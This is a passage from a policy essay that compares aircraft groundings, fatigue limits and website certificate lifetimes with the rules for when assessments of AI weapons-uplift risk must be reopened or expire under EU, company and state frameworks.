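Estimating crashes over the life of a fleet can also make an urgent danger look remote. Fifteen crashes over several decades averages one every few years, which may seem to leave time for a software update. Nobody could tell from the calculation when the first would happen, and its main assumptions rested on a single accident that investigators did not yet understand.

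### How the grounding spread

China and Indonesia grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash. That same day, the FAA sent other regulators a notice that supported keeping it in service. The United Kingdom, Australia and EASA also grounded it on 12 March. EASA said it could not rule out a common cause, while the FAA still said it had found no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the aircraft on 13 March after its experts compared satellite tracking data from the two flights, and the United States followed a few hours later.

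The FAA had some reasons for waiting. The preliminary flight data it received on 11 March were too raw to compare properly with those from the Lion Air crash. According to AVweb, early information about how the crew had set up the aircraft even suggested that MCAS might not be responsible. But an FAA engineer had drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the relevant FAA limit. Airlinerwatch (2023) reports that the draft remained unfinished and never reached managers for review because detailed flight data were lacking.

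The regulators had much the same evidence, so they disagreed mainly about what to do without proof. The FAA wanted data linking the crashes before it would ground the aircraft, while EASA and the Chinese regulator wanted the data before they would let it fly. The FAA's rule avoids costly, unnecessary groundings when most suspicions turn out to be false, but it was the wrong rule after two fatal crashes of a new design in less than five months. HSToday reports that the inspector general found the agency had broadly followed its own procedures, which suggests that the procedures were a large part of the problem.

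The American grounding lasted 20 months, until November 2020, according to a letter from Sen. Grassley's office. Operators then had to install new software and meet other conditions, including pilot training. EASA did its own review rather than simply accepting the American decision, added some conditions and let the aircraft return in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. A state of design that reacts too slowly can lose the trust that makes other countries accept its approvals. Under an AI treaty, a government that defended its own developer's model for too long could lose that trust too.

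### The MD-11 grounding

The FAA acted differently in November 2025, after a UPS cargo MD-11 lost its left engine during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, on the 4th. The plane crashed into an industrial area, killing three crew members and 12 people on the ground.

Four days later the agency issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2025-23-51* (2025), which banned further flight until operators had inspected each aircraft and made any necessary repairs using an FAA-approved method. The FAA described the order as an interim action. It acted before investigators knew why the engine had come off, because the same thing could happen to other MD-11s.

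On 14 November the FAA replaced this order with a broader one that added nine more models from the DC-10 and MD-10 families, because their engine mountings were similar. The published version, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), puts the number of affected aircraft on the American register at 167. The FAA could use similarity, which the FDA uses to clear medical devices, to extend a restriction within days because it knew which designs shared the part.

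The FAA's decision to ground the MD-11 was easier than its decision on the 737 MAX. An engine had visibly come off the wing, so nobody could blame the pilots. The MD-11 was an old freighter with few operators, and UPS and FedEx had already stopped flying theirs on Boeing's recommendation, whereas in 2019 Boeing was defending its best-selling new aircraft. The comparison therefore can't prove that the FAA has become more cautious, but the MD-11 case shows that a regulator can ground a fleet within days without knowing the cause.

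The MD-11 was grounded for about six months. Kulisch's *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* reports that in May 2026 the FAA approved a Boeing procedure that requires operators to replace a bearing in the engine mounting. Operators must also inspect the mounting more often. In an April 2026 letter, Rep. McGarvey of Kentucky had urged the agency to ground the MD-11 permanently. UPS retired its 26 aircraft. FedEx returned the MD-11 to service and plans to retire it by 2032, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026).

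### Twenty-three years of missed warnings

The grounding was prompt, but it followed a long failure to act on earlier evidence. The engine mounting contains a round bearing held between two metal lugs. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, described fatigue cracks around the whole inside of the bearing's outer ring in its *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*. Once that ring broke, the lugs carried the load unevenly, cracked and eventually gave way.

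Boeing first heard of a broken ring on an MD-11 in 2002. Sean Broderick's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (Aviation Week, 2026) describes ten such failures before the UPS crash. Operators reported seven of them to Boeing and four to the FAA, including only two reported to both, and reported one to neither. AVweb's *NTSB: Tuesday Focuses On MD-11 Pylon Bearing Reports* explains that the FAA's database was hard to search for trends because people had entered part names and codes inconsistently.

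Boeing also misjudged the failures it knew about. In September 2007 a maintenance company found a broken ring and a cracked lug. Boeing's internal review board concluded that the problem was "not a safety issue", because it expected the second lug to hold if the first one failed. An FAA adviser told the hearing that the information about the cracked lug never entered the formal safety process, and that the conclusion might have been different if it had. McDonnell Douglas, which designed the aircraft, had called the same kind of bearing failure a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 bulletin, according to Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

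Because of that judgement, Boeing warned the airlines through service letters, which manufacturers normally use for routine information. In the letters, sent in 2008 and 2011, it recommended an improved bearing but did not require it. Neither letter mentioned damage to the lugs. UPS read both and decided it did not need to act, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says UPS Didn’t Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect* (2026). In *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (Betz, 2026), the airline blames Boeing's assessment for that decision. When UPS inspected its 26 aircraft after the crash, it found broken rings on three.

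Regulators need to sort reports by seriousness. Boeing alone sends the FAA about 4,000 a year under its safety agreement. Roughly half concern potential safety issues, and between 50 and 100 lead to directives. If the FAA fully investigated every report, it would spend most of its time on problems that need no directive. But this sorting depends heavily on the manufacturer's first judgement. In this case, each new failure looked minor because Boeing had already decided that such failures were minor.

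By early 2009 Boeing had received at least three reports of broken rings. A rule requiring a new outside review after the third report, whatever Boeing thought of them, would have reopened the question more than 16 years before the crash. According to Aviation Week, the current process would open a separate case for each similar event, which could prompt the FAA to step in. A rule for reopening findings about AI models would also need to count reports regardless of the developer's judgment, because a developer that has judged one worrying report harmless is likely to judge the next one the same way.

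A formal review in 2014 made things worse by delaying inspections. Boeing asked to postpone the first advanced inspection of 104 parts of the MD-11's structure, including the lugs, from 19,900 flights to 29,260. It supported the request with a calculation of fatigue life, although the cracked lug in 2007 had come from an aircraft with only 6,058 flights. The FAA agreed. The aircraft that crashed in Louisville had made about 21,000 flights, so its inspection would already have been due under the old limit, though nobody can know whether inspectors would have found the damage.

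### An end date for the fatigue evidence

Although the type certificate does not expire, the metal fatigue evidence behind it is now valid only up to a limit. This rule grew out of an accident in Hawaii on 28 April 1988, when an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost about 18 feet of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed with everyone else on board.

The aircraft was 19 years old and had made 89,680 flights, mostly short trips between islands. The cabin expands slightly each time the crew pressurises it, so many short flights cause more fatigue than a few long ones. Small cracks had formed at neighbouring rivet holes and joined up. Engineers call this *widespread fatigue damage*. Ordinary inspections can miss it because each crack may be too small to find, even though together the cracks can badly weaken the structure.

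The FAA had issued a directive on this problem about six months earlier, but it required inspection of only some of the fuselage joints that Boeing had recommended checking. The NTSB concluded that the failure had probably started at a joint the directive left out, and listed the directive's limited scope among the contributing causes.

The FAA's 2010 rule, *Aging Airplane Program*, required manufacturers to set a *limit of validity* for many large jets. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines this as the number of flights, flight hours or both within which the manufacturer has shown that widespread fatigue damage will not occur. Airlines may not fly an aircraft beyond this limit. The rule came 22 years after the Aloha accident, though the FAA had issued many directives on ageing aircraft in between.

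The limit depends on use, so different aircraft reach it on different dates. With a limit of 60,000 flights, an aircraft that makes six flights a day reaches it after about 27 years, while one that makes two a day would take 82. A calendar limit would retire the second aircraft too early or the first too late. The right unit depends on what causes the decay. Repeated flights cause metal fatigue, but neither age nor the number of conversations has an obviously equivalent effect on an AI model.

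Anyone can apply to extend the limit. The Code of Federal Regulations (*14 CFR Part 26*) treats an extension as a major design change, so the applicant must produce new evidence for the longer period, for example from fatigue tests or from taking apart old aircraft. The limit covers only widespread fatigue, so it does not protect against a badly designed bearing that cracks after 6,000 flights, or against faulty software.

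### A yearly check on each aircraft

EU rules also set a time limit for individual aircraft. Most need an *airworthiness review certificate*, which lasts one year. A reviewer examines the aircraft and its records, checking among other things that the operator has carried out every applicable directive, recorded all repairs and replaced parts that have reached their life limits. If the same approved organisation has managed the aircraft throughout, and approved workshops have maintained it, the certificate can be extended twice for a year at a time, so the aircraft may go three years between full reviews.

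The United States has no equivalent certificate. Under eCFR's *§ 21.181 Duration*, an aircraft's airworthiness certificate stays valid as long as the aircraft is registered there and its owner maintains it properly. American airlines rely on continuous maintenance programmes instead, and privately owned aircraft normally need a yearly inspection.

The European review cheaply checks whether people have obeyed earlier orders. A similar check for an AI product could confirm that the version in use is the one the authority cleared and that the developer has applied every restriction since. It would cost far less than a new uplift trial, but it would not show whether the original clearance was right. A 737 MAX with perfect records would have passed a European review in February 2019, because MCAS was part of the approved design.

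## Why internet and security certificates are given short lives

The EU is removing end dates from medicine approvals and may do the same for medical devices, but the internet industry is shortening the lives of its certificates. In early 2020 a new website certificate could last 825 days. One issued today can last at most 200 days, and from March 2029 the limit will be 47 days. The industry chose shorter lives largely because its way of withdrawing bad certificates works poorly.

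### What a website certificate asserts

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor who has intercepted the connection. The site proves its identity with a TLS certificate (TLS is the encryption behind "https" addresses). The certificate links a domain name, such as example.com, to a public key, and only the holder of the matching private key can use the certificate. A *certificate authority*, or issuer, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Typically, it gives the applicant a random code to place on the site, then checks that the code is there.

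A certificate shows only that its holder controls the domain, a claim narrow enough to check easily. It does not show that the site is honest, and a fraudster can get a valid certificate for any domain they own.

A certificate's claim about who controls a domain can become false before the certificate expires. Suppose a bakery gets a one-year certificate in May and sells its domain in June. The old owner still has a working certificate and key for 11 months, and could use them to impersonate the new owner, although they would also have to divert visitors' traffic. A thief who copies a site's private key can impersonate that site in the same way. Sometimes the issuer makes a mistake when checking who controls the domain, and the certificate is wrong from the first day.

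An incorrect certificate stops being valid when its issuer revokes it or when it expires. Revocation works only if the browser receives notice of it, but the browser can detect expiry without any message by checking the date in the certificate against its clock.

### Why revocation often fails

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that issuers and browser makers agree between themselves, require an issuer to revoke a certificate within 24 hours if someone has stolen the key or the domain check was unreliable. For most other problems, the issuer has five days. But the rules do not require browsers to check for revocations, though a note recommends it.

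A browser can ask a certificate's issuer whether the certificate has been revoked, using a system called OCSP. If no answer comes, most browsers connect anyway, according to *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025). An attacker who can intercept a connection can usually block this query too, so the check fails when it is most needed. Adam Langley, then a Google engineer, compared the check in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps when you crash. Browsers could refuse to connect without an answer, but then an outage at one issuer would make thousands of working websites unreachable.

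Live checks also let the issuer see which sites people visit. This was the main reason Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, closed its OCSP service in August 2025, as Aas (2025) explains in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Chrome generally does not make live checks, according to The Chromium Projects' *CRLSets*.

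The alternative is to send every browser a list of revoked certificates. The full lists come to about 300 megabytes, too much to download every day, so Chrome receives a selection. Mozilla's *CRLite* puts that selection at about 35,000 of the four million revocations, or 1%. Mozilla has found a way to compress the whole set, and since 2025 Firefox on desktop computers has checked every revocation. This uses about 300 kilobytes of data a day, with updates every 12 hours. So revocation can work, at least technically. But Firefox has only a small share of the browser market, and even a perfect list doesn't help if the issuer hasn't revoked a certificate that it should have.

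Issuers sometimes miss their deadlines for revoking faulty certificates because revocation would do too much damage. In 2020 Let's Encrypt found a fault in its checks that affected about three million certificates. Site owners had replaced about 1.7 million of them by the deadline, and Let's Encrypt left more than a million others in place to avoid breaking the sites using them. None of its certificates lasted more than 90 days, so the remaining faulty ones soon expired. In 2024 another issuer, DigiCert, had to revoke about 83,000 certificates within 24 hours. One customer obtained a court order against DigiCert, and the company gave some customers several more days.

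A developer can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own servers much more easily than an issuer can revoke a certificate, because it can switch the model off. An international ban would be more like revoking a certificate, since every state relying on a clearance would have to hear that it had ended and then act. An end date in the original record would work even if the news never reached them. Neither withdrawal nor an end date would work for copies of an open-weight model. Certificates expire reliably because browsers enforce the date, and the software that runs a downloaded model has no such check.

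### Two limits, on the certificate and on the evidence

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum adopted a schedule (ballot SC-081v3) that limits both the life of a certificate and the age of the domain check behind it. An issuer renewing a certificate can reuse an earlier check if it is at most $R$ days old when the issuer signs the new certificate. If that certificate lasts $L$ days, the check can be $R + L$ days old when the certificate expires.

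| Date of issue | Maximum life ($L$) | Maximum age of domain check at issue ($R$) | Maximum age of check at expiry ($R + L$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

Certificates need both a limit on how long they last and a limit on how long issuers can reuse the check behind them. If the Forum had cut certificates to 47 days but still let issuers reuse a check for 398 days, a site could have renewed its certificate eight times on the same check, which could have been 445 days old when the last certificate expired. Renewing an uplift clearance on old red-teaming results would have the same flaw.

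Srivastava's method for AI approvals is stricter than the web rule in one respect, because a permission ends as soon as any evidence it depends on expires. The web rule requires the evidence to be fresh only on the day the certificate is issued, so the certificate stays valid as the evidence ages.

The schedule also sets different limits for different kinds of evidence. Some certificates name the organisation behind a site, and issuers check that name against company records or by contacting the organisation. The limit on reusing those checks fell from 825 days to 398 in March 2026, with no further cut planned. Company names change less often than control of a domain, and checking them takes more human work.

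Wilson (2024), in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*, explained that the 47-day limit lets issuers offer 45-day certificates with a two-day safety margin. Many sites renew when two-thirds of a certificate's life has passed. For a 45-day certificate, that would be day 30, leaving 15 days to fix a failed renewal.

Each new limit applies only to certificates issued after it takes effect. A certificate issued on 14 March 2026 could still run for 398 days, until April 2027. This avoids a single deadline like the one that overwhelmed Europe's medical-device assessors.

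### The argument over the last step

Clint Wilson of Apple proposed the schedule, with support from Google, Mozilla and the issuer Sectigo. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstentions. All four browser makers that voted were in favour.

Six years earlier, issuers had rejected a milder proposal, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2*, to cut the maximum life from 825 days to about 13 months. Twenty issuers voted against it and 11 in favour, although all seven browser makers supported it. Its sponsors had pointed out that an issuer could use an 825-day-old check for a certificate lasting another 825 days, so a mistake might go uncorrected for four and a half years. Apple then announced that, from September 2020, its browser would reject new certificates lasting more than 398 days, and other browser makers followed. The issuers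 had no practical choice, since few customers would buy a certificate that browsers refused.

At least six of the issuers that voted no in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted yes in 2025. This time they had four years to prepare for the final step.

In 2025 the sponsors argued mainly that a certificate describes the facts on the day it is issued and becomes less reliable over time. Shorter lives also limit the damage from issuers' mistakes and make it easier to replace weak encryption methods across the web. The sponsors considered revocation a useful complement but too unreliable to depend on alone, because several parties have to act before it protects anyone.

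TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer, abstained. It accepted the general case for shorter lives but called the cut from 100 days to 47 too drastic. In *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025), the email thread in which members voted, it argued that nobody could show users how much risk a 100-day certificate posed. It also feared that sites unable to automate renewal would give up encryption, because browsers show a small warning for an unencrypted site but a full-page one for an expired certificate. Scott Helme, a security researcher who sells training on certificates and supports shorter lives, dismissed this fear as unreasonable. He said he did not understand TWCA's point about risk, and he did not estimate the benefit of the cut.

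TWCA was right that the evidence for the last step, from 100 days to 47, was thin. *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma and colleagues, 2023), the best study the sponsors cited, examined cases where someone had access that let them impersonate a domain they did not control, for instance after it changed hands. It estimated that cutting the maximum life from 398 days to 90 would reduce such access by 75%. This is good support for most of the schedule, but the ballot gave no comparable figure for the last step.

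HARICA, a Greek academic certificate issuer, made the most detailed case for stopping at 100 days, in *Discussion Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025). It compared certificates to passports, which last five to ten years because people seldom change their names, and asked what share of domains change owners each year. If the share was small, it argued, issuers should watch ownership records and focus on domains that had changed hands. In effect, HARICA proposed using a change of ownership as a reopening trigger instead of shortening the validity period. This would miss a stolen key, because a theft leaves no public record.

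HARICA also observed that an issuer with a faulty checking method will not fix it by checking more often. It still voted for the schedule, saying it expected members to adjust the dates if evidence showed they were unworkable.

### When a certificate lapses by accident

Expiry can also cause outages, because a certificate that is still accurate stops working if nobody renews it. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for most of a day for up to 32 million customers of the British operator O2. Microsoft's Teams service failed for about three hours in February 2020 for the same reason. During the US government shutdown of January 2019, the internet security firm Netcraft counted more than 80 expired certificates on government websites, whose usual staff were on unpaid leave.

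An expired certificate can also disable a safety measure. In 2017 hackers spent 76 days inside the systems of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. A device meant to inspect traffic could not read it, because its certificate had expired many months before. When staff renewed the certificate, they noticed the attack almost immediately.

### Security certificates that need human testing

Some security certificates, including those for FIPS 140, Common Criteria and ISO/IEC 27001, last for years because renewing them takes skilled people. FIPS 140 is the American and Canadian government standard for encryption hardware and software. Common Criteria is an international scheme for testing products such as smart cards and firewalls, and about 30 countries recognise its certificates. ISO/IEC 27001 covers how a whole organisation manages information security.

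| Scheme | Normal term | Position after the term ends |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | Five years | Agencies may keep the product in existing systems if they accept the risk, but should not choose it for new ones |
| Common Criteria | Five years | The certificate moves to an archive; owners can go on using the product, and each buyer decides whether to accept it |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Three years, with yearly audits | The organisation can go on operating but cannot claim to be certified |

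For FIPS 140, an accredited laboratory tests the product and government reviewers check the results, often after a wait of more than a year. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the programme with a Canadian agency, keeps separate lists of active, historical and revoked validations. A validation moves to the historical list when its term ends, or earlier if the rules change. In July 2022 NIST moved many products there because they did not meet its newer rules for exchanging encryption keys. It also set 21 September 2026 as the last active day for all validations under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, even those with time left. Revocation is more serious, and government agencies may not rely on a revoked validation.

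The historical list would be a useful model for an AI ban. If a clearance lapsed, existing, vetted customers could keep access while new ones were blocked, and a finding of material uplift could end access for everyone. But an agency that keeps an old encryption product mostly puts its own data at risk. Customers of a model that gives weapons uplift would put strangers at risk, so they should not decide whether that risk is acceptable.

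To reduce its backlog, NIST has also issued interim validations after a lighter review. These last two years instead of five, so an approval based on less checking expires sooner.

Slow testing also makes it harder to fix faults. A FIPS validation covers a particular version of a product, so a version with a security patch must go through the programme again before it is validated. An agency may therefore have to choose between a validated product with a known flaw and a corrected one without validation. NIST's faster route for urgent patches shortens this period but does not remove it. A rule that ended a model's uplift clearance whenever the model changed could similarly discourage its developer from strengthening its safeguards.

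Common Criteria, unlike the other schemes, lets the maker of an unchanged product ask for a *re-assessment*, in which a laboratory repeats the search for weaknesses using current attack methods. An AI evaluator could similarly retest an unchanged model using the latest prompts and tools. The EU's version of Common Criteria, which began issuing certificates in 2025, also has a five-year limit, though a national authority can approve a longer term.

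ISO/IEC 27001 certification runs on a three-year cycle. Auditors examine the whole management system at the start, sample parts of it in each of the next two years, and carry out a full recertification before the third year ends. An organisation that misses this deadline has six months to complete the outstanding work and restore its certificate. After that, it must repeat at least the main part of the initial audit. The yearly audits can reveal a decline long before the certificate expires, but they mostly check whether the organisation follows its own procedures, and an organisation that passes can still suffer a security breach.

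### Cheap renewal comes first

Very short lives became practical for website certificates because software could renew them without human help. A program on the web server requests a new certificate, puts the issuer's random code where the issuer can check it, and installs the result, usually within minutes. Let's Encrypt has offered this service free since 2015, with certificates that last 90 days. Before then, certificates typically lasted one or two years, according to the Asia-Pacific internet address registry (APNIC, 2026). The industry therefore had about a decade of experience with automatic renewal before it voted for a 47-day limit.

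Let's Encrypt is moving ahead of the schedule. Its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) sets a default lifetime of 64 days from 10 February 2027, with 45-day and six-day certificates as options. The default will fall to 45 days by 2028, according to Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025). The shortest-lived certificates barely need revocation, and the Forum's rules do not require it for them.

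A site that renews a 45-day certificate every 30 days does so about 12 times a year, at almost no cost. An uplift trial like Active Site's is far too slow and expensive to repeat that often, since its eight weeks of sessions alone lasted longer than a 47-day certificate will. Software could confirm every few weeks that a developer was still running the version that passed, with the same safeguards, and could rerun the benchmarks, but it could not repeat a trial with human participants. A clearance that depended on such a trial would need a much longer life or some other way of catching errors between trials.

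## What current AI rules require when a risk assessment ages

Laws, codes and company policies already set deadlines for reviewing the risks of the most capable AI models. These deadlines show what developers and governments have so far been willing to accept, though nobody wrote them for a weapons ban.

In a hypothetical case, a developer clears a model and releases it in January. In April, outside researchers publish a way of prompting it that gives beginners much more help with biology. The developer has changed nothing. Who must reassess the clearance, and by when, depends on which rules apply.

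### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, a class meant for the most capable models. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires every signatory to assess whether its model could enable CBRN attacks or large-scale cyberattacks.

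Before putting a model on the market, the developer writes a *Model Report* for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). For example, if a clearance relied on beginners failing at laboratory work, the conditions should include evidence that beginners now succeed with the model's help. These conditions serve the same purpose as the thresholds in a device maker's surveillance plan.

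The developer must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its explanation has been materially undermined (Measure 7.6). The Code gives five examples:

- One of the listed conditions has come true.
- The model has changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing for each answer.
- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
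- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the assessment was inaccurate, or testing methods have materially improved.

The last of these, the most unusual, makes a better test grounds for reopening an old finding, even if the model hasn't changed and nobody has come to harm. It can therefore catch clearances that were wrong from the start. In the hypothetical case, the April prompting method would probably be sufficient grounds.

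The deadline for updating a risk assessment depends on what made the update necessary. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish a full reassessment before releasing the change. If the cause is external, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the finished update. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it first sends a shorter interim report.

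### The six-month clock

A developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, even if no event requires it. Each update involves a full reassessment, but the developer can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. Unlike the rules for website certificates, the Code sets no maximum age for reused evidence. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. A six-monthly update would therefore seldom include a new laboratory trial like Active Site's.

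A developer can skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. It can also skip the update if the model's capabilities, its tendencies, and the tools and computing power available to it have not changed since the last report.

The exception for unchanged models is sensible if it only spares developers from filing the same report twice. But a fixed date is most useful for catching changes nobody has noticed, and the exception removes that date if the developer has noticed no change. If the developer's staff miss the April research, they will not update the report in April, and in July they may conclude that the model is unchanged and skip the regular update too.

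The scope of the exception depends on what "capabilities" means. The glossary describes elicitation as work to "enhance" a model's capabilities, which implies that better prompting changes them. On that reading, a developer would have to check for better elicitation before claiming the exception. If the word instead means the most that a model's parameters could ever do, an unchanged model always qualifies, and its developer might never have to file another six-monthly report. The first reading is better for weapons uplift, since users can get more out of a model whose parameters stay the same. However, the developer decides first whether the exception applies, and the AI Office may not learn of a mistake until much later.

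In the meantime, developers must still run lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, at points they choose in advance, which can be calendar dates. These tests could reveal the problem if the developer keeps its prompts up to date, but rerunning January's benchmark with January's prompts would not.

The six-month rule also covers only the developer's most capable models. It can stop covering an older model when a stronger one appears, even if millions of people still use the older one. Developers release new models so often that many could lose coverage before their first update is due. That suits a regulator who mainly wants to track the most capable models. It would be a mistake under a weapons ban, because an old model is just as helpful to an attacker after its developer releases a better one.

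### Clearance by similarity

The "similarly safe or safer" rule works much like the American 510(k) procedure for medical devices. The developer compares its new model with a *safe reference model* and must satisfy three conditions. First, it must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no other known difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

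The developer of a qualifying model does not have to make the six-monthly updates, have outside evaluators test the model, or publish a summary of its Model Report.

The reference model must normally have been through a full assessment. This should prevent long chains of comparisons, provided the AI Office does not accept a shortened assessment as a full one. But a model on the market when the Commission published the Code in July 2025 can also serve as a reference, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The FDA similarly accepted devices on sale before 1976 as references.

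That date matters for uplift because participants in the Scale AI study gained large uplift from models, including OpenAI's o3, that were available before the Code came out. A developer could argue that a new model no better than o3 is similarly safe. The AI Office would have a strong case if it replied that the study is itself a reasonable ground for doubting o3 as the reference.

If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or to complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped. The exemption from those parts then ends, but the model can stay on sale throughout. The developer may have to act sooner if the reference model is involved in a serious incident, because that is also a ground for updating the report on the model compared with it. This improves on American device law, under which a recall of the predicate need not lead to any review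 of later devices. Six months would still be a long time to offer a model to the public after its main safety argument had failed.

### AI certificates that do expire

Some approvals under the AI Act expire. The European Commission's *Article 44* page sets out the rules for certificates that notified bodies issue for *high-risk* AI systems. A certificate lasts at most five years for AI in certain products that other EU safety laws already cover, and at most four for listed sensitive uses, such as biometric identification. The provider can have it extended after a re-assessment. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline.

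The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 to simplify it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the four- and five-year limits on AI certificates did not change. The EU kept these fixed terms while removing them for medicines and considering doing the same for medical devices.

A provider also needs a new assessment if it substantially modifies the system. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Predetermined change plans for American medical devices work in much the same way.

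These certificates would not help with weapons uplift because they cover systems built for particular high-risk purposes, not general-purpose models. Many high-risk systems never receive one either, because providers assess their own products for most of the listed uses. A facial-recognition system could therefore have a certificate that expires after four years, while the Code of Practice sets no expiry date for the assessment of a model that might help with a biological weapon.

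The Act also lets a national authority authorise the use of a high-risk system before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting lives. The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues, and the other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Company policies can be stricter than the law in some respects. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly available models. An older model therefore stays in the reporting cycle while it is publicly available, whereas under the EU Code it can drop out.

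Each report describes the position on a *coverage date*, up to 30 days before publication. Important evidence that arrives the day after that date may not appear in a risk report for about seven months, because the current report may not come out for 30 days and the next follows six months later. In the hypothetical case, Anthropic might not have to deal with the April method until November.

Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Neither rule requires a new analysis when people learn to use an old model better.

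Earlier versions did have a trigger for this. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would fully assess a new or existing model in either of two situations:

- The model's *effective compute* had risen at least fourfold since the last full assessment. This measure combines extra computing with better training methods, so a fourfold rise means the model performs as if the company had trained the earlier one with four times as much computing.
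- Six months' worth of further training and better elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic counted this in calendar time because it had no good measure of how much those improvements added.

Anthropic aimed to finish the assessment within about a month. Under that policy, it would have reassessed the hypothetical model by about August, even if nobody had noticed the April research. Elapsed time was a crude proxy for progress in elicitation, but using it meant that nobody had to detect that progress first.

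Under Version 2.2, Anthropic would also act as though a model had crossed a danger threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. It would then strengthen the safeguards or use temporary measures and, if neither was enough, replace the model with a less capable one. GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the original policy included a promise to pause development and deployment if adequate protections were not ready.

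Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now explains in each risk report whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and it presents its most ambitious safety measures as recommendations for the whole industry. The company argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is a serious argument against one company binding itself, but it would be much weaker under an international ban, which would apply the same limits to Anthropic's competitors.

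### A deadline missed by three days

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that one round in 2024 finished three days late. The company's models stayed on sale. It said the delay had allowed better elicitation and posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months.

Anthropic had a reasonable case for the longer interval. It had found in a review that the three-month schedule pushed its teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness. It also found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. Omitting these techniques can lead to a false clearance even when the test is done on time.

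Still, the company that missed the deadline also judged how much the delay mattered and then doubled the time allowed. An outside authority might have made the same decision, but other states would have had more reason to trust that decision. Anthropic now commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, so they could find that a risk report was late but not that a clearance in it was wrong.

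### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with tests tied to computing power. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic chose a factor of four, and the differences suggest that none of the three companies had a firm basis for its number.

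Both later relied less on fixed numbers. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI evaluates frontier models before release, and again if a significant change in how it offers a model, such as releasing the parameters, means that the earlier report no longer reasonably applies. The framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower limit on what the model can do, and OpenAI commits to reassessing its evaluations as needed when techniques improve. That commitment would cover the April prompting method, but it sets no date for the reassessment.

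Google DeepMind relies on its alert thresholds, but under the September 2025 version of its framework it could test more often or lower a threshold if models were improving too quickly. These changes would help catch a new model that improves faster than expected, but they would apply to an old model only if the company included it in the next round of testing.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some voluntary company practices compulsory. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, either every three months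 or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

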